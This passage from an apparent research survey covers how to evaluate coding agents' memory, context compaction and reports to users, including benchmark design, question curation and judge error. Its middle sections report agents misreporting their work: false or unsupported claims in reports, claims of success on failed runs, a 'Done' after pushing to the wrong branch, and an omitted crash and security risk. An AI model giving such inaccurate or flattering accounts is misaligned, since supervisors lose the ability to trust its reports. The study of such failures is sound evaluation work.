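The memory system receives the trajectories one at a time and returns at most 200,000 tokens of evidence, and the same reader answers the questions for every system. Wu and colleagues ran controls on the questions without false premises. The best model scored 14.1 per cent with no context. GPT-5.4-mini scored 65.3 per cent when it received only the trajectories that contained the answer, and 86.3 per cent when it received just the relevant passages and some notes, so finding the right trajectory is only part of the difficulty.

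The team's own AgentRunbook-C was the best memory system on the full task, scoring 72.5 per cent. It saves the trajectories as ordinary files and has a coding agent search them. Codex without these additions scored 69.3 per cent but took about three minutes per question, and the strongest conventional retrieval system scored 48.5 per cent.

*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates coding questions from software bugs and their known fixes rather than from an agent's run. A language model extracts facts from each bug and fix, then checks which of them a reader could rediscover in the code. The team keeps a bug only if at least two important facts are not in the code. They add misleading material to bring the history to between 10,000 and 500,000 tokens, and test that each question is solvable without giving its answer away. This method scales better than expert annotation, but the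 questions are about the bug, not an agent's failed attempts or the order of its commands. The size of the set is unclear because the paper gives 670 verified bugs in one place and 4,289 in another.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reader, the best system, A-Mem, answered 75 per cent of these questions correctly at the longest length, compared with 20 per cent without a memory system. A-Mem stores linked notes and revises them as new ones arrive. Another system, LightMem, discards old material more aggressively and did worse than the baseline without memory.

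MemGym also reports "memory-isolated" scores, the difference between a model's results with and without a memory system, for both live tasks and questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.8 per cent of 1,041 coding tasks with or without a memory system, while summaries raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success on τ²-bench from 50.0 to 58.7 per cent. Xu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate memory as an ability, because in a live task the memory changes the agent's later actions. The comparison may also be noisy. In a second τ²-bench experiment with the same model and number of tasks, the score without memory was 57.6 per cent, so the two baselines differ by almost as much as the reported gain.

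### Factory's test of compaction

Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) applies the design to compaction in real work. Factory sells a coding agent, and it compared its own compaction method with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it was ranking its own product. The data were 36,611 messages from production sessions of users who had opted in. At each of several hundred points, Factory compacted the same stretch of conversation by all three methods and asked four questions about it:

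- a recall question, such as "What was the original error message?";
- an artifact question about which files the agent had modified and how;
- a continuation question, such as "What should we do next?";
- a decision question about what the user and agent had settled on.

The judge, GPT-5.2, scored the answers from 0 to 5 on six dimensions. Accuracy covers technical details, context awareness covers the current state of the work, and artifact trail covers knowledge of the files the agent has created, changed or read. The other three are completeness, instruction following and continuity, which is whether work could continue without fetching information again.

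| Dimension | Factory | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.04 | 3.74 | 3.43 |
| Context awareness | 4.01 | 3.56 | 3.64 |
| Artifact trail | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| Completeness | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| Continuity | 3.80 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Instruction following | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.92 |
| Overall, as published | 3.70 | 3.44 | 3.35 |

Factory's documentation still gave the same figures in June 2026. Factory describes the overall scores as unweighted averages of the six dimensions, but they don't match those averages, which are 3.96, 3.77 and 3.72. The averages rank the three methods in the same order, with smaller gaps. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the judge applied different criteria to different types of question.

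Factory attributes its lead to the structure of its summary, which has fixed sections for the user's intent, changed files, decisions and next steps. Each compaction adds only the newly removed messages, whereas Anthropic's method rewrites the whole summary every time. In one debugging session, an answer based on Factory's summary included the error code and the exact address that had failed, while an answer based on OpenAI's compressed text mentioned only a login problem. But Factory's summaries were also about twice as long as OpenAI's, because Factory's method removed 98.6 per cent of the tokens and OpenAI's removed 99.3 per cent. The comparison with Anthropic's method, which removed 98.7 per cent, is fairer.

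Factory's grading is looser than AMA-Bench's. The judge didn't always have a reference answer, and no trace determines the answer to "What should we do next?" Factory didn't tell the judge which method was used for each answer, but the judge also received the compacted context, whose format could have revealed the method.

Factory published none of the three controls. All the methods scored poorly on the artifact trail, for example, and Factory concludes that tracking files needs a separate mechanism. That may be right, but the rubric gives its top score of 5 only for perfect knowledge of every modification, so even a model with the whole session in its context might have scored well below that.

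## Measuring what an agent's reports leave out

An agent's report to its user condenses a run much as a compaction summary does, so evaluators can test it in the same way. They give one reader the reports instead of a memory store and compare its answers with those of a reader who has the full record. Xu and colleagues built CTXGAP on this comparison. An agent that loses details in compaction can sometimes recover them by reopening a file, but a supervisor who reads only the reports may not know that anything is missing.

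### Four checkpoints in each of 37 repairs

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, where hidden tests decide whether a repair works. The agent, which runs on a model called HY4-preview, receives four instructions in turn:

1. Investigate the problem without changing the code.
2. Implement a fix.
3. Run the tests and report the result.
4. Assess the remaining risk.

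Xu and colleagues save a checkpoint after each instruction, which gives 148 checkpoints for the 37 tasks. At each checkpoint, a model extracts individual facts from the record, sorts them into ten categories, including failures, progress, decisions and risks, and rates their importance. A model then writes questions about a sample of the facts in each category that received one of the top two ratings. Xu and colleagues kept 4,799 of the 4,855 questions, dropping those that the full-context reader never got even partly right and those whose answers the task description revealed.

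A reader answers each question three times from each of three views. The report view contains the user's instructions and the agent's final message from every turn so far. The scrollback view contains what a user could see by scrolling back through the terminal, where long outputs may be shortened. The full context adds complete tool outputs and the model's reasoning. The agent also answers the questions, on a fork that makes no tool calls. A judge gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and "unknown" gets 0.

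### The weight and the gap

Sampling from every category gives small categories too much influence on a plain average. CTXGAP corrects this with a weight. If a category has N eligible facts at a checkpoint and n of them became questions, each of those questions has the weight

w = N / n.

Suppose a checkpoint has 20 eligible facts about failures and 6 about decisions. The evaluator samples 5 failures and 3 decisions, and a reader of the reports scores 0.4 on the failures and 0.8 on the decisions. Each failure question then stands for 20/5 = 4 facts and each decision question for 6/3 = 2. The weighted accuracy is

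(5 × 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 2 × 0.8) / (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) = 12.8 / 26 ≈ 0.49.

The plain average over the eight questions is 0.55. It is too high because decisions make up three eighths of the sample but less than a quarter of the eligible facts.

The main result is the difference in weighted accuracy between the two views:

gap = accuracy with the full context − accuracy with the reports.

If the full-context reader scored 0.9 on both categories in the example, the gap would be 0.41 with weights and 0.35 without them. The weights in the main CTXGAP sample were less extreme, ranging from 1.01 to 1.82. They don't correct for importance, and the sample contains slightly too many facts with the top importance rating. Correcting for that as well raises the gap by 0.9 percentage points.

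### What readers could recover

| What the reader received | Average length in characters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Reports, running commentary and command headers | 13,065 | 63.9% |
| Terminal scrollback | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full context without reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |
| Nothing extra: the agent answers on a fork | not applicable | 93.6% |

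Answers based on the agent's reports were 40.7 points less accurate than answers based on the full context (95 per cent interval 37.3 to 43.8). Forgetting cannot be the main cause, because the agent itself scored 93.6 per cent when asked the questions. Most of the missing information was also in the commands and their outputs, since removing the model's reasoning from the full context lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points.

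The gap also appeared when the repair succeeded. Of the 37 fixes, 30 passed the hidden tests. At the final checkpoint of those 30 runs, readers scored 57.1 per cent from the reports and 91.9 per cent from the full context, a gap of 34.8 points. Readers scored higher with the full context in 28 of the 30 tasks.

The gap varied widely by category. For failures, the agent on its fork scored 82.3 points higher than the reader of the reports, so the reader scored at most about 18 per cent. The gap was 64.3 points for rejected options and 28.5 for risks. In one run on pytest, a Python testing tool, the agent backed up its changes and reverted the files to test the original code. The test command then crashed before any test ran, and the agent had to restore its work from the backup and try again. In its reports, the agent gave the eventual test results but didn't mention the crash.

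The 37 tasks were not a random sample, and a higher share of them were easy problems than in the full set of 76. The gap was larger on the other 39 tasks, at 46.2 points. On 12 tasks run in three different harnesses, the gap was between 39.0 and 49.0 points.

### Mentioned without enough detail

A fact can be hard to recover even when the report refers to it. While repairing Django, a web framework, the agent wrote two scripts to test how Django starts a database program. Its report mentioned a test with a fake copy of that program, but didn't name the scripts or explain what each did. A reader with only the reports could not answer a question about the scripts.

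To measure how common this was, two people examined 195 facts that readers had recovered less well from the reports than the agent had on its fork. They estimated that 55.4 and 59.2 per cent of the gap came from facts mentioned in too little detail, and 42.1 and 33.7 per cent from facts not mentioned at all. Both intervals for the first category include 50 per cent, so it may not account for most of the gap. An automatic classifier had attributed 71.1 per cent of the gap to facts "not conveyed", which could easily be misread as facts the reports never mentioned.

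Xu and colleagues then added text to the reports about 99 facts that both annotators considered mentioned but insufficiently explained. Mentioning the fact again made no detectable difference to accuracy (−0.2 points). Adding evidence from the trace raised accuracy by 18.9 points compared with the extra mention. Part of that gain is artificial, because the system had access to the reference answer when it selected the evidence, and some passages nearly contained the answer. Without the 11 passages that overlapped most with the reference answer, the gain was 13.8 points.

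Whether a report has enough detail also depends on the question. Few users need the names of two temporary test scripts, and sufficiently detailed questions would make any short report look inadequate. But such details don't explain the whole gap, which was still 36.9 points on 74 questions that two models judged answerable without exact names, paths or commands.

### Better reports at the same length

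A longer report can hold more facts, so a fair test of reporting has to control for length. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the accumulated reports at roughly their original total length, using the full context. Across 129 checkpoints, readers scored 67.2 per cent with the original reports and 75.5 per cent with ordinary rewrites. Rewrites that gave priority to the categories with the largest losses scored 75.7 per cent. (This experiment used a different selection of checkpoints and questions, so its scores aren't comparable with the 52.0 per cent above.)

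The gain of about eight points shows that the same space could have held more of the recoverable facts. The agent might not have written such reports by itself, though, because it wrote one turn at a time, while the rewriting model had everything up to the checkpoint at once. Telling the rewriting model which categories to favour added only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

In another experiment, on 30 of the 76 tasks, a model added a summary to the existing reports. An ordinary request to summarise progress raised accuracy only from 51.2 to 51.8 per cent. Asking for fixed sections raised it to 59.7 per cent, and asking for a summary focused on failures, facts, progress and the environment raised it to 68.6 per cent. But the focused summaries were more than three times as long as the ordinary ones. When Xu and colleagues trimmed both to similar lengths, the focused summaries'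 advantage was 2.4 points. Guidance on what to include therefore seems to help mainly when the summary can also be long enough to cover it.

### Whether the missing facts matter

Reports are supposed to leave some facts out, so a 40.7-point gap is a fault only to the extent that the missing facts would have been useful.

Xu and colleagues had two models, HY4-preview and one from DeepSeek, label 200 questions by whether a supervisor would need the answer to judge progress or risk or to choose the next step. The models agreed on 86.6 per cent of the questions that both labelled. On 125 questions that both labelled relevant, readers scored 55.3 per cent from the reports and 91.4 per cent from the full context. The 36.1-point gap suggests that the reports leave out some facts a supervisor would need.

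No human supervisor checked these labels, and the models set a low bar for relevance. HY4-preview labelled about four in five of the scored questions relevant. The models also judged each fact separately, without weighing its value against the added length of the report. A supervisor might find each of 50 facts useful and still not want to read all 50. The gap was larger for irrelevant facts, at 53.2 points with one model's labels and 49.6 with the other's, which is some evidence that the agent was selecting sensibly. This evidence is weak, because after reweighting to match the full set of questions, the gap was larger for relevant facts under DeepSeek's labels.

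A simulation tested whether omitted facts would change a supervisor's instructions. A model wrote the agent's next instruction from the reports alone, from the reports plus an omitted fact, and from the reports plus a fact they already contained. Adding the omitted fact changed the instruction more often than repeating a reported one, by 18.9 points. But in a manual check of seven instructions written with an omitted fact, only one explicitly addressed that fact. The simulation therefore gives little reason to think that fuller reports would have led to better supervision, and nobody has yet repeated it with people.

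### How the four instructions shape the run

CTXGAP's questions go to separate readers and forks, but its four instructions affect the run itself because each makes the agent stop and report. A user who delegates a whole repair may receive only a single message at the end, so the accumulated reports may contain more than a typical user would see. Accuracy was only 23.9 per cent with the latest report alone, although an agent that knew it would write just one report might have made it more complete.

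The instructions also require the agent to report its test results at the third checkpoint and its remaining concerns at the fourth. The 34.8-point gap after successful repairs was therefore measured after the user had asked about risk, so it can't show whether the agent would have mentioned a risk without being asked. Over all 37 runs, the gap was 42.1 points at the first checkpoint, 45.3 at the second, 43.9 at the third and 34.5 at the fourth. The request to assess risk may have caused the final drop, but the questions also change between checkpoints, so the design can't isolate the request's effect.

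Agents sometimes left out important details even when asked. In another Django repair, the agent worked out that its change could cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. The error would appear when someone changed their password and then used the site from another device. By the fourth checkpoint, the agent had still not mentioned this condition in any of its reports.

### Reports in everyday coding sessions

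Sessions with real users have no staged instructions. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of such sessions from public code repositories whose developers chose to install a logging tool. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 of these sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They extracted the claims in each agent's final message and matched them to the logged tool calls. In the 5,115 sessions with usable data, the final message referred to an average of 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions.

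That figure measures something different from CTXGAP's 52.0 per cent, which sounds much better. It counts every action equally, whether the agent opened a file or deleted a database. The matching also links each claim to at most one action, so an agent that wrote "I updated the date format in all twelve files" would get credit for one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. With this matching, four claims can cover at most 6.8 per cent of 59 actions, so most of the measured omission follows from reports being short.

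Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's second measure has the same problem. They had a model read only the report and list the types of action it implied, then scored the list against the log. The average F1 was 0.202. Against a log of 59 actions, a list of four correct actions and no mistakes would score only 0.127. CTXGAP's questions are less sensitive to length because they concern selected facts, although the selection depends on which facts a model rates as important.

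For these sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted the agent's stated plan, its logged actions and its report into sequences of six broad types of step, such as reading, writing and executing. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the logged actions at least as well as the plan. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the logged actions (rank correlation 0.55 over 2,327 sessions). Readers may therefore learn least about the improvised parts of a run. The six types are too coarse to show that any particular claim was false, and the analysis covers only sessions in which the agent stated a plan.

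### Omission and false statement

An omission is something in the trace that the report leaves out, and a misstatement is a claim in the report that the trace contradicts or doesn't support. In the weather run, the report "I set the timeout to 45 seconds, and all 44 tests pass" would be true, but it would omit the earlier attempt with 60 seconds, when one test still failed. "I set the timeout to 60 seconds, and all 44 tests pass" would be a misstatement because the successful run used 45. "The program now copes with slow servers" might be true, but it would also be a misstatement because nothing in the trace supports it.

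Questions drawn from the trace are suited to finding omissions, but they can miss false claims about things that never happened. If an agent reports that it uploaded its changes when it did not, the trace has no upload to ask about. Finding such claims requires checking each of the report's claims against the trace, much as QuestEval takes questions from the summary as well as the source.

A reader can give a wrong answer even when the report contains nothing false. In CTXGAP, readers gave wrong answers about 213 of the facts behind the gap. A model classified 171 of these facts as entirely missing from the reports, so the readers had probably guessed. The other 42 account for only 2.1 per cent of the gap, so the gap is almost entirely a measure of omission.

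Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat and checked their claims against the earlier conversation and tool records. In 162 reports (37.2 per cent), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. Some claims remained unresolved because records were missing, so the true share could be higher. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got a similar figure, 35.3 per cent of individual claims, but drew no conclusion from it because the model that checked the claims agreed poorly with a person. The two studies also share a source of sessions, so neither independently confirms the other.

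Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3 per cent of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the changes had gone to a different branch from the one the user had asked about. A reader who saw only the passing tests would have had no reason to doubt the report.

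These cases came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. Of the 16,118 problems it identified, 22.6 per cent involved inaccurate reports by the agent. The study counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so it can find false claims that users notice but will miss most omissions, because users can't object to the omission of a fact they don't know.

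False claims of success are easier to count when software records whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent's last message claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks, but only 3 per cent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change the device. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks differ in other ways. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, agents claimed success in 75.8 per cent of the failed runs where they explicitly recorded success or failure. The AppWorld agents used older models, such as GPT-4o.

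Checking claims one at a time can help find misstatements. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and its trace and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7 per cent of those that human annotators had marked. The same model found 87.0 per cent, with fewer false alarms, when a more structured procedure had it identify each claim and compare it with the trace. That procedure also included guidance based on the known types of error, so the claim-by-claim approach may not account for all of the improvement.

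Honesty and completeness should be scored separately. The report "I worked on the parser" contains no false claim about the date-parser run, but it would answer almost none of the probe questions. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage reports like this. They suggest comparing overstated, accurate and overcautious reports of the same work. All three should get the same task score, and the accurate report should get the highest reporting score.

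## Checking and filtering the questions

When a reader can't answer a question from an agent's reports, the reports may be incomplete, the question may be faulty, or the judge may have rejected a correct answer. Evaluators have to rule out the last two explanations before they can treat a score as a measure of the agent.

### Six faults and their tests

The reference answer may be wrong, as Xu and colleagues document in three cases from CTXGAP. In one, the reference treats a test result as confirmed in the agent's final turn, although the agent had reported it as an earlier result and said it had not rerun the test. A reader who repeated the agent's account would be marked wrong. To find such errors, a second person or model answers the question from the full trace without seeing the reference, and someone checks the cited step if that answer differs from the reference. The three known errors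 could change CTXGAP's accuracy for the reports by at most about 0.04 points, but nobody has estimated how many others there are.

A question may have several valid answers, as "What was the timeout?" does in the weather run. A program may be able to detect this by comparing the answers at every step the wording could refer to. If it can't, several readers can answer the question from the full trace. If they disagree and each can point to supporting evidence, the question is ambiguous, and a majority vote would hide the problem.

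Some questions can be guessed from the task description. To detect them, a reader answers each question several times, seeing only the question and the description. CTXGAP rejects a question only if this reader gets full marks on all three attempts, so a question guessed correctly on two of the three stays in.

Questions can also be written so that they are less likely to give away their answers. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests agents on the records of a simulated company, and the model that words its questions never sees the answers. A program then rejects any question that contains the answer, a document's identifier or a suggestive phrase. Some clues may remain, since the tested model scored higher without access to the records than with it, at 0.220 versus 0.063 on questions about cause and effect and 0.487 versus 0.359 on questions about whether something had happened. These sets have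 only 27 and 39 questions, and searching can also mislead an agent, but Flynt treats a small advantage from access as a reason to tighten the questions.

One question may reveal the answer to another question asked of the same fork. To test for this, a reader can try to answer each question while seeing the other questions but not the trace.

The evidence for a question may be missing, perhaps because the harness shortened an output or the pointer leads to the wrong step. A reader given only the cited steps should be able to answer the question. If it fails but succeeds with the full trace, the pointer is wrong or incomplete. Bad pointers don't always affect the scores much. When Xu and colleagues removed 86 questions with mismatched identifiers, CTXGAP's gap between reports and full context rose only from 40.7 to 41.1 points.

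Finally, a question may ask for trivial detail. Human annotators noticed that some CTXGAP references required exact commands, import names or line numbers that the question didn't need. Where two models agreed that an answer required such exact text, the gap was 47.9 points, about 11 more than for questions that both models judged answerable without it. Within tasks, the interval for this difference was wide, from −0.8 to 23.3 points. Triviality is also hard to judge. Two people agreed on whether a question needed exact detail only 74.4 per cent of the time, and Xu and colleagues dropped a separate label for overspecified questions after annotators disagreed about it in a pilot. Labelling these questions and reporting their results separately is therefore safer than deleting them.

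### A curation procedure

The cheapest checks should come first, so that people spend their time on questions a program can't settle.

1. Run automatic checks. A program confirms that each pointer leads to a step before the cut-off, that any quoted text is there, and that the reference answer has the required form. It also searches for the answer in the question, the task description and the other questions, and flags near-duplicates.
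2. Hold a full-context trial. At least two models answer each question several times from the complete trace. Neither should serve as a reader in the main measurement.
3. Hold a no-context trial. The same models answer from the task description alone, and then with the other questions added if several will share a fork.
4. Have people review the results. They examine every question that failed a trial and a random sample of those that passed, and they decide whether to keep, repair or reject each one.
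5. Freeze the set before any system under test answers it.

The random sample in step 4 is meant to catch errors that the models share. If two models misread a log in the same way as the model that wrote the question, all three will agree on a wrong answer.

After a failed trial, the evaluator should examine the question and log the outcome. For each rejection or repair, the log should contain the original question and reference, the evidence, the check that failed, the replies, the reason for the decision and who made it. Anyone who doubts a rejection can then put the question back and recompute the result.

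The log should also record the versions of the models and instructions. CTXGAP's records list version 3.0 of the instructions for 23 tasks and version 3.2 for the other 14. The original source of version 3.0 is no longer available. The gap was 38.6 points in the first group and 43.9 in the second. Xu and colleagues compared the surviving requests from 32 runs and found the same fixed wording in the parts they checked. But the two groups also contain different tasks, so it isn't possible to tell whether the version affected the gap.

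### What an exact quote guarantees

*When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict automatic check to its test set of 2,000 questions about 1,207 runs. The runs come from ISETrace, a collection of 23,132 synthetic runs in which the tool calls were actually executed in isolated operating systems. A language model writes each question and must support it with one or more exact quotes from the tools' inputs or outputs. A program accepts a quote only if it appears exactly once in the cited log entry, and stores the position of each character.

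This rule excludes invented quotes and makes every pointer precise, but it doesn't ensure that the quote answers the question. For example, "What was the timeout?" would pass with the quote "timeout = 60" from step 15 of the weather run, although 30 and 45 are equally good answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a question can satisfy the rule without being natural, unambiguous or fully supported.

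They therefore audited a random sample of 500 questions. Two model reviewers judged each question, a further pass settled their disagreements, and a person reviewed all the judgments. Of the questions, 99.2 per cent were valid and 99.8 per cent were answerable. The evidence was accurate for 96.0 per cent and complete for 96.2 per cent. 469 questions passed all four tests and 31 failed at least one. At that rate, about 124 of the 2,000 questions would have a fault even though all their quotes are exact.

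The person saw the models' judgments instead of labelling the questions independently. They changed 24 records, all among the 135 on which the model reviewers had disagreed substantively, and accepted all 365 on which the reviewers agreed. This may be because agreement between the models is a reliable sign of a sound question, or because the person deferred to the models when they agreed.

Faulty questions seem to have made little difference to the study's comparison of retrieval methods. Wang and colleagues recomputed the results on 367 audited questions that had no faults and whose type label the human reviewer had confirmed. The top five methods kept their order on all seven main measures.

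They also ran two control trials on 315 audited questions that involved linking or combining facts. With no evidence, a model answered only four questions (1.27 per cent) correctly, so guessing rarely worked. With all the evidence quotes, it answered 86.35 per cent correctly. The other 43 questions had passed the audit, so most of those failures probably came from the answering model or the judge, and deleting all 43 as faulty would mainly remove hard questions.

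### Filters that use scored replies

CTXGAP's filter removed 56 of the original 4,855 questions, 54 of them because the full-context reader scored zero on all three attempts. Xu and colleagues filtered the questions using the same replies that they used for the results.

Removing these 54 questions biases the gap upward. Each question contributes its full-context score minus its report score to the gap. All 54 have a full-context score of zero, so each contributes zero or less, and removing them raises a positive average. The filter as a whole raised full-context accuracy by 0.85 points and report accuracy by 0.29, which widened the gap by 0.56 points.

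The effect was small because the full-context reader was nearly always right, but it can be much larger with a weaker reader. Suppose every question is sound and the reader has a 40 per cent chance of answering each one correctly on any attempt. It will fail all three attempts on 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, of the questions. If the evaluator removes those, the reader's average on the remaining 78.4 per cent is 0.40/0.784, or 51 per cent, which is 11 points higher even though none of the removed questions was faulty.

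The share of questions the filter removes also depends on the model that supplies the replies. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt the whole measurement with a DeepSeek model, the same rule removed 186 of 4,986 questions, or 3.7 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent in the original.

An evaluator can filter the questions using one set of replies and measure using another, preferably from different models. The remaining questions will still be those that the filtering model could answer, so the result is worth publishing both with and without the filter.

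### CTXGAP's audits of wording, models and grades

Filtering can remove bad questions, but it can't show whether the result depends on the wording of the references or the choice of models. Xu and colleagues tested these dependencies separately.

Rewording 300 reference answers changed many individual grades but narrowed the gap only from 40.2 to 39.2 points (interval for the change, −4.2 to +2.4 points). The sample deliberately included many questions on which the two views had received different grades, so its gap isn't an estimate for the full set.

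A reader might also do well on questions written by the same model because they are worded the way it would word them. To test this, Xu and colleagues had HY4-preview and DeepSeek each write questions about the same 413 facts, then had each model answer both sets. A third model, GLM, graded all the answers.

| Question writer | Reader | Accuracy from reports | Accuracy from full context | Gap in points |
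|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY4-preview | HY4-preview | 52.1% | 90.0% | 37.9 |
| HY4-preview | DeepSeek | 50.1% | 84.6% | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek | HY4-preview | 48.8% | 88.7% | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 45.6% | 85.5% | 39.8 |

The gap was large in all four combinations, so it doesn't depend on one model answering its own questions. However, HY4-preview extracted the underlying facts in each. In the separate DeepSeek measurement, DeepSeek also extracted the facts and graded the replies, and the gap was 39.8 points (95 per cent interval 34.8 to 45.6). Both measurements used the same 37 runs, so they test the measurement method but not whether other runs would give the same result.

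To check the machine's grades, Xu and colleagues had two people grade 810 replies, half from each view, without knowing which view the reader had seen. The two annotators agreed on 88.8 per cent. On the 360 questions suitable for estimating the overall result, the gap was 41.0 points with the machine's grades and 40.5 with the annotators' average grades. When each task counted equally, the gap was 1.4 points larger with the machine's grades than with the annotators', with an interval from −1.4 to 4.5. The machine's grading therefore didn't create the gap, though it may have widened it by a few points.

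Another audit compared forks of the agent with readers of its reports under a more lenient rubric, which counted a reply as correct as long as it conveyed what the question requested. Accuracy rose from 93.5 to 97.2 per cent for the forks and from 51.4 to 54.0 per cent for the readers. The original grading had been somewhat strict with both, and the gap between them grew by only 1.1 percentage points.

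### How judge errors distort a gap

These audits are necessary because even a judge that treats both views alike will change the measured gap. Let a be the true share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (false credit), and r the share of correct answers that it rejects (false rejection). Ignoring partial credit,

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

Assume, for illustration, that f is 5 per cent and r is 10 per cent. If the true accuracies are CTXGAP's 92.7 per cent with the full context and 52.0 per cent with the reports, the judge will report

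0.927 × 0.90 + 0.073 × 0.05 = 83.8 per cent

and

0.520 × 0.90 + 0.480 × 0.05 = 49.2 per cent.

The gap shrinks from 40.7 to 34.6 points. When the error rates are the same for both views, the true gap is multiplied by 1 − r − f, which is 0.85 here. This reduces the measured difference between the views but can't create one.

A judge that makes errors at different rates for two readers can make one look more accurate than the other when they are equally accurate. Suppose one reader answers from the full context and the other from the reports, and both are right 80 per cent of the time. The judge accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers from each, but rejects 5 per cent of the first reader's correct answers and 15 per cent of the second's. The measured accuracies are then 77 and 69 per cent, an eight-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

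Such an imbalance is plausible because the reference answer comes from the trace. A reader with the trace can repeat its exact wording, while a reader of the reports often has only the agent's paraphrase. In the rewording audit, grades were less stable for answers from reports than for answers from the trace.

To detect unequal errors, people should grade samples from both views without knowing which view each sample came from, and the evaluator should calculate f and r separately for each view. Small samples leave these rates uncertain. If a judge accepts five of 100 answers that people marked wrong, its true rate of false credit could be between about 2 and 11 per cent.

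### Model judges and deterministic checks

Having a program do the grading can also reduce judge error. In Flynt's GroundEval, the agent submits its answer in fixed fields, and the program compares them with the simulated company's event log. It also checks the agent's tool calls against rules about what the agent should search and which documents it may use. The same answer and trace always receive the same score.

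In one example, the question was whether a page had been created on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that it did not exist. Two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, rated the agent's answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval's answer score was 0.000.

The model judges in this comparison were given only the question and the agent's prose. Without a reference answer or the trace, they could rate only how plausible the answer sounded. A judge given the reference "the page exists" could easily have assessed the answer. The example is therefore better evidence for giving model judges a reference, as CTXGAP does, than for abandoning them.

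Flynt's tool checks can show whether an agent looked for a page or just guessed correctly that it doesn't exist, which comparing its answer with a reference can't. A fork without tools can't search, so its answer to a probe question is graded only by comparison with the reference.

A deterministic score can also be consistently wrong. If the rules omit a place where the evidence could be, every agent that looks there loses credit. Flynt has people review the rules before use. His results come from 96 questions, one tested model and one simulated company, so they show how the checks work more than how often the checks are right.

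### When rules misread a trace

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) compared rules of this kind with human judgment. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on 15 per cent of calls. One rule labelled an agent as having verified a result if the agent repeated an earlier calculation.

One of the researchers reviewed a selection of 81 traces, and the rule matched the human label on 67 of them, or 82.7 per cent. The reviewer found no verification in 75 of the traces, so labelling every trace "no verification" would have matched on 92.6 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. In 12 of the 14 errors, the rule counted a repeated call as verification when it wasn't a check, for example when an agent was stuck in a loop. In the other two, the rule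 missed verification because the agent had explained why a result was wrong but hadn't recalculated it.

Better rules may not solve this problem. Two annotators who had not seen any of the labels reviewed another sample, and the kappa between them was also 0.29, so people apparently don't agree on what counts as verification in a trace. That makes "Did the agent verify the result?" a poor probe question. "How many times did the agent calculate 2 × 3?" is better because a program can count the calculations.

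A rule may also leave some cases undecided. Another of Adeniji and colleagues' rules checked whether an agent had used a faulty value, and for one model it found no clear sign either way in 56 of 155 cases. A revised rule left only six of the same cases undecided. The agent's behaviour hadn't changed, so a report that gave only the rates would have made the rule change look like a change in the agent. A report therefore needs to count undecided cases separately and give each revised rule a new version number.

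Formatting and technical failures can look like wrong answers too. In a chemistry task, one model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 runs, but in 17 of those it stated the correct value in its prose. Another model scored 52 per cent when server failures counted as errors, and 97 per cent on the runs that the server handled correctly.

Even a correct grade for one reply may not hold for another reply to the same question. Adeniji and colleagues repeated some arithmetic problems under identical conditions, with random sampling switched off. One model got 34 of 432 problems, or about 8 per cent, right in one run and wrong in the other. Replies to probe questions may vary just as much, so it makes sense to ask each question several times, as CTXGAP does.

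### Thousands of questions from 37 tasks

Repeated replies to the same question are not independent evidence, and neither are multiple questions about the same run. CTXGAP has 4,799 questions, but they come from only 37 tasks, with one run each. If an agent writes an unusually thin report on one task, readers will do badly on most of the roughly 130 questions about it. The same event can also produce questions at several checkpoints, and Xu and colleagues did not remove the overlapping questions.

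An interval that treats the questions as independent will therefore be too narrow. If each question contributed either 1 or 0 to the gap, the standard error for 4,799 independent questions would be √(0.407 × 0.593/4,799), or 0.7 points, and the interval would be plus or minus 1.4 points. The published interval, 37.3 to 43.8, is more than twice as wide. To calculate it, Xu and colleagues drew 37 tasks at random from the 37, allowing repeats, kept all the questions from each task they drew, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this process 10,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results. Wang and colleagues similarly resample whole runs in ISETrace.

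The loss of information follows a standard formula. With m questions per task and an average correlation ρ between questions from the same task, the variance is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

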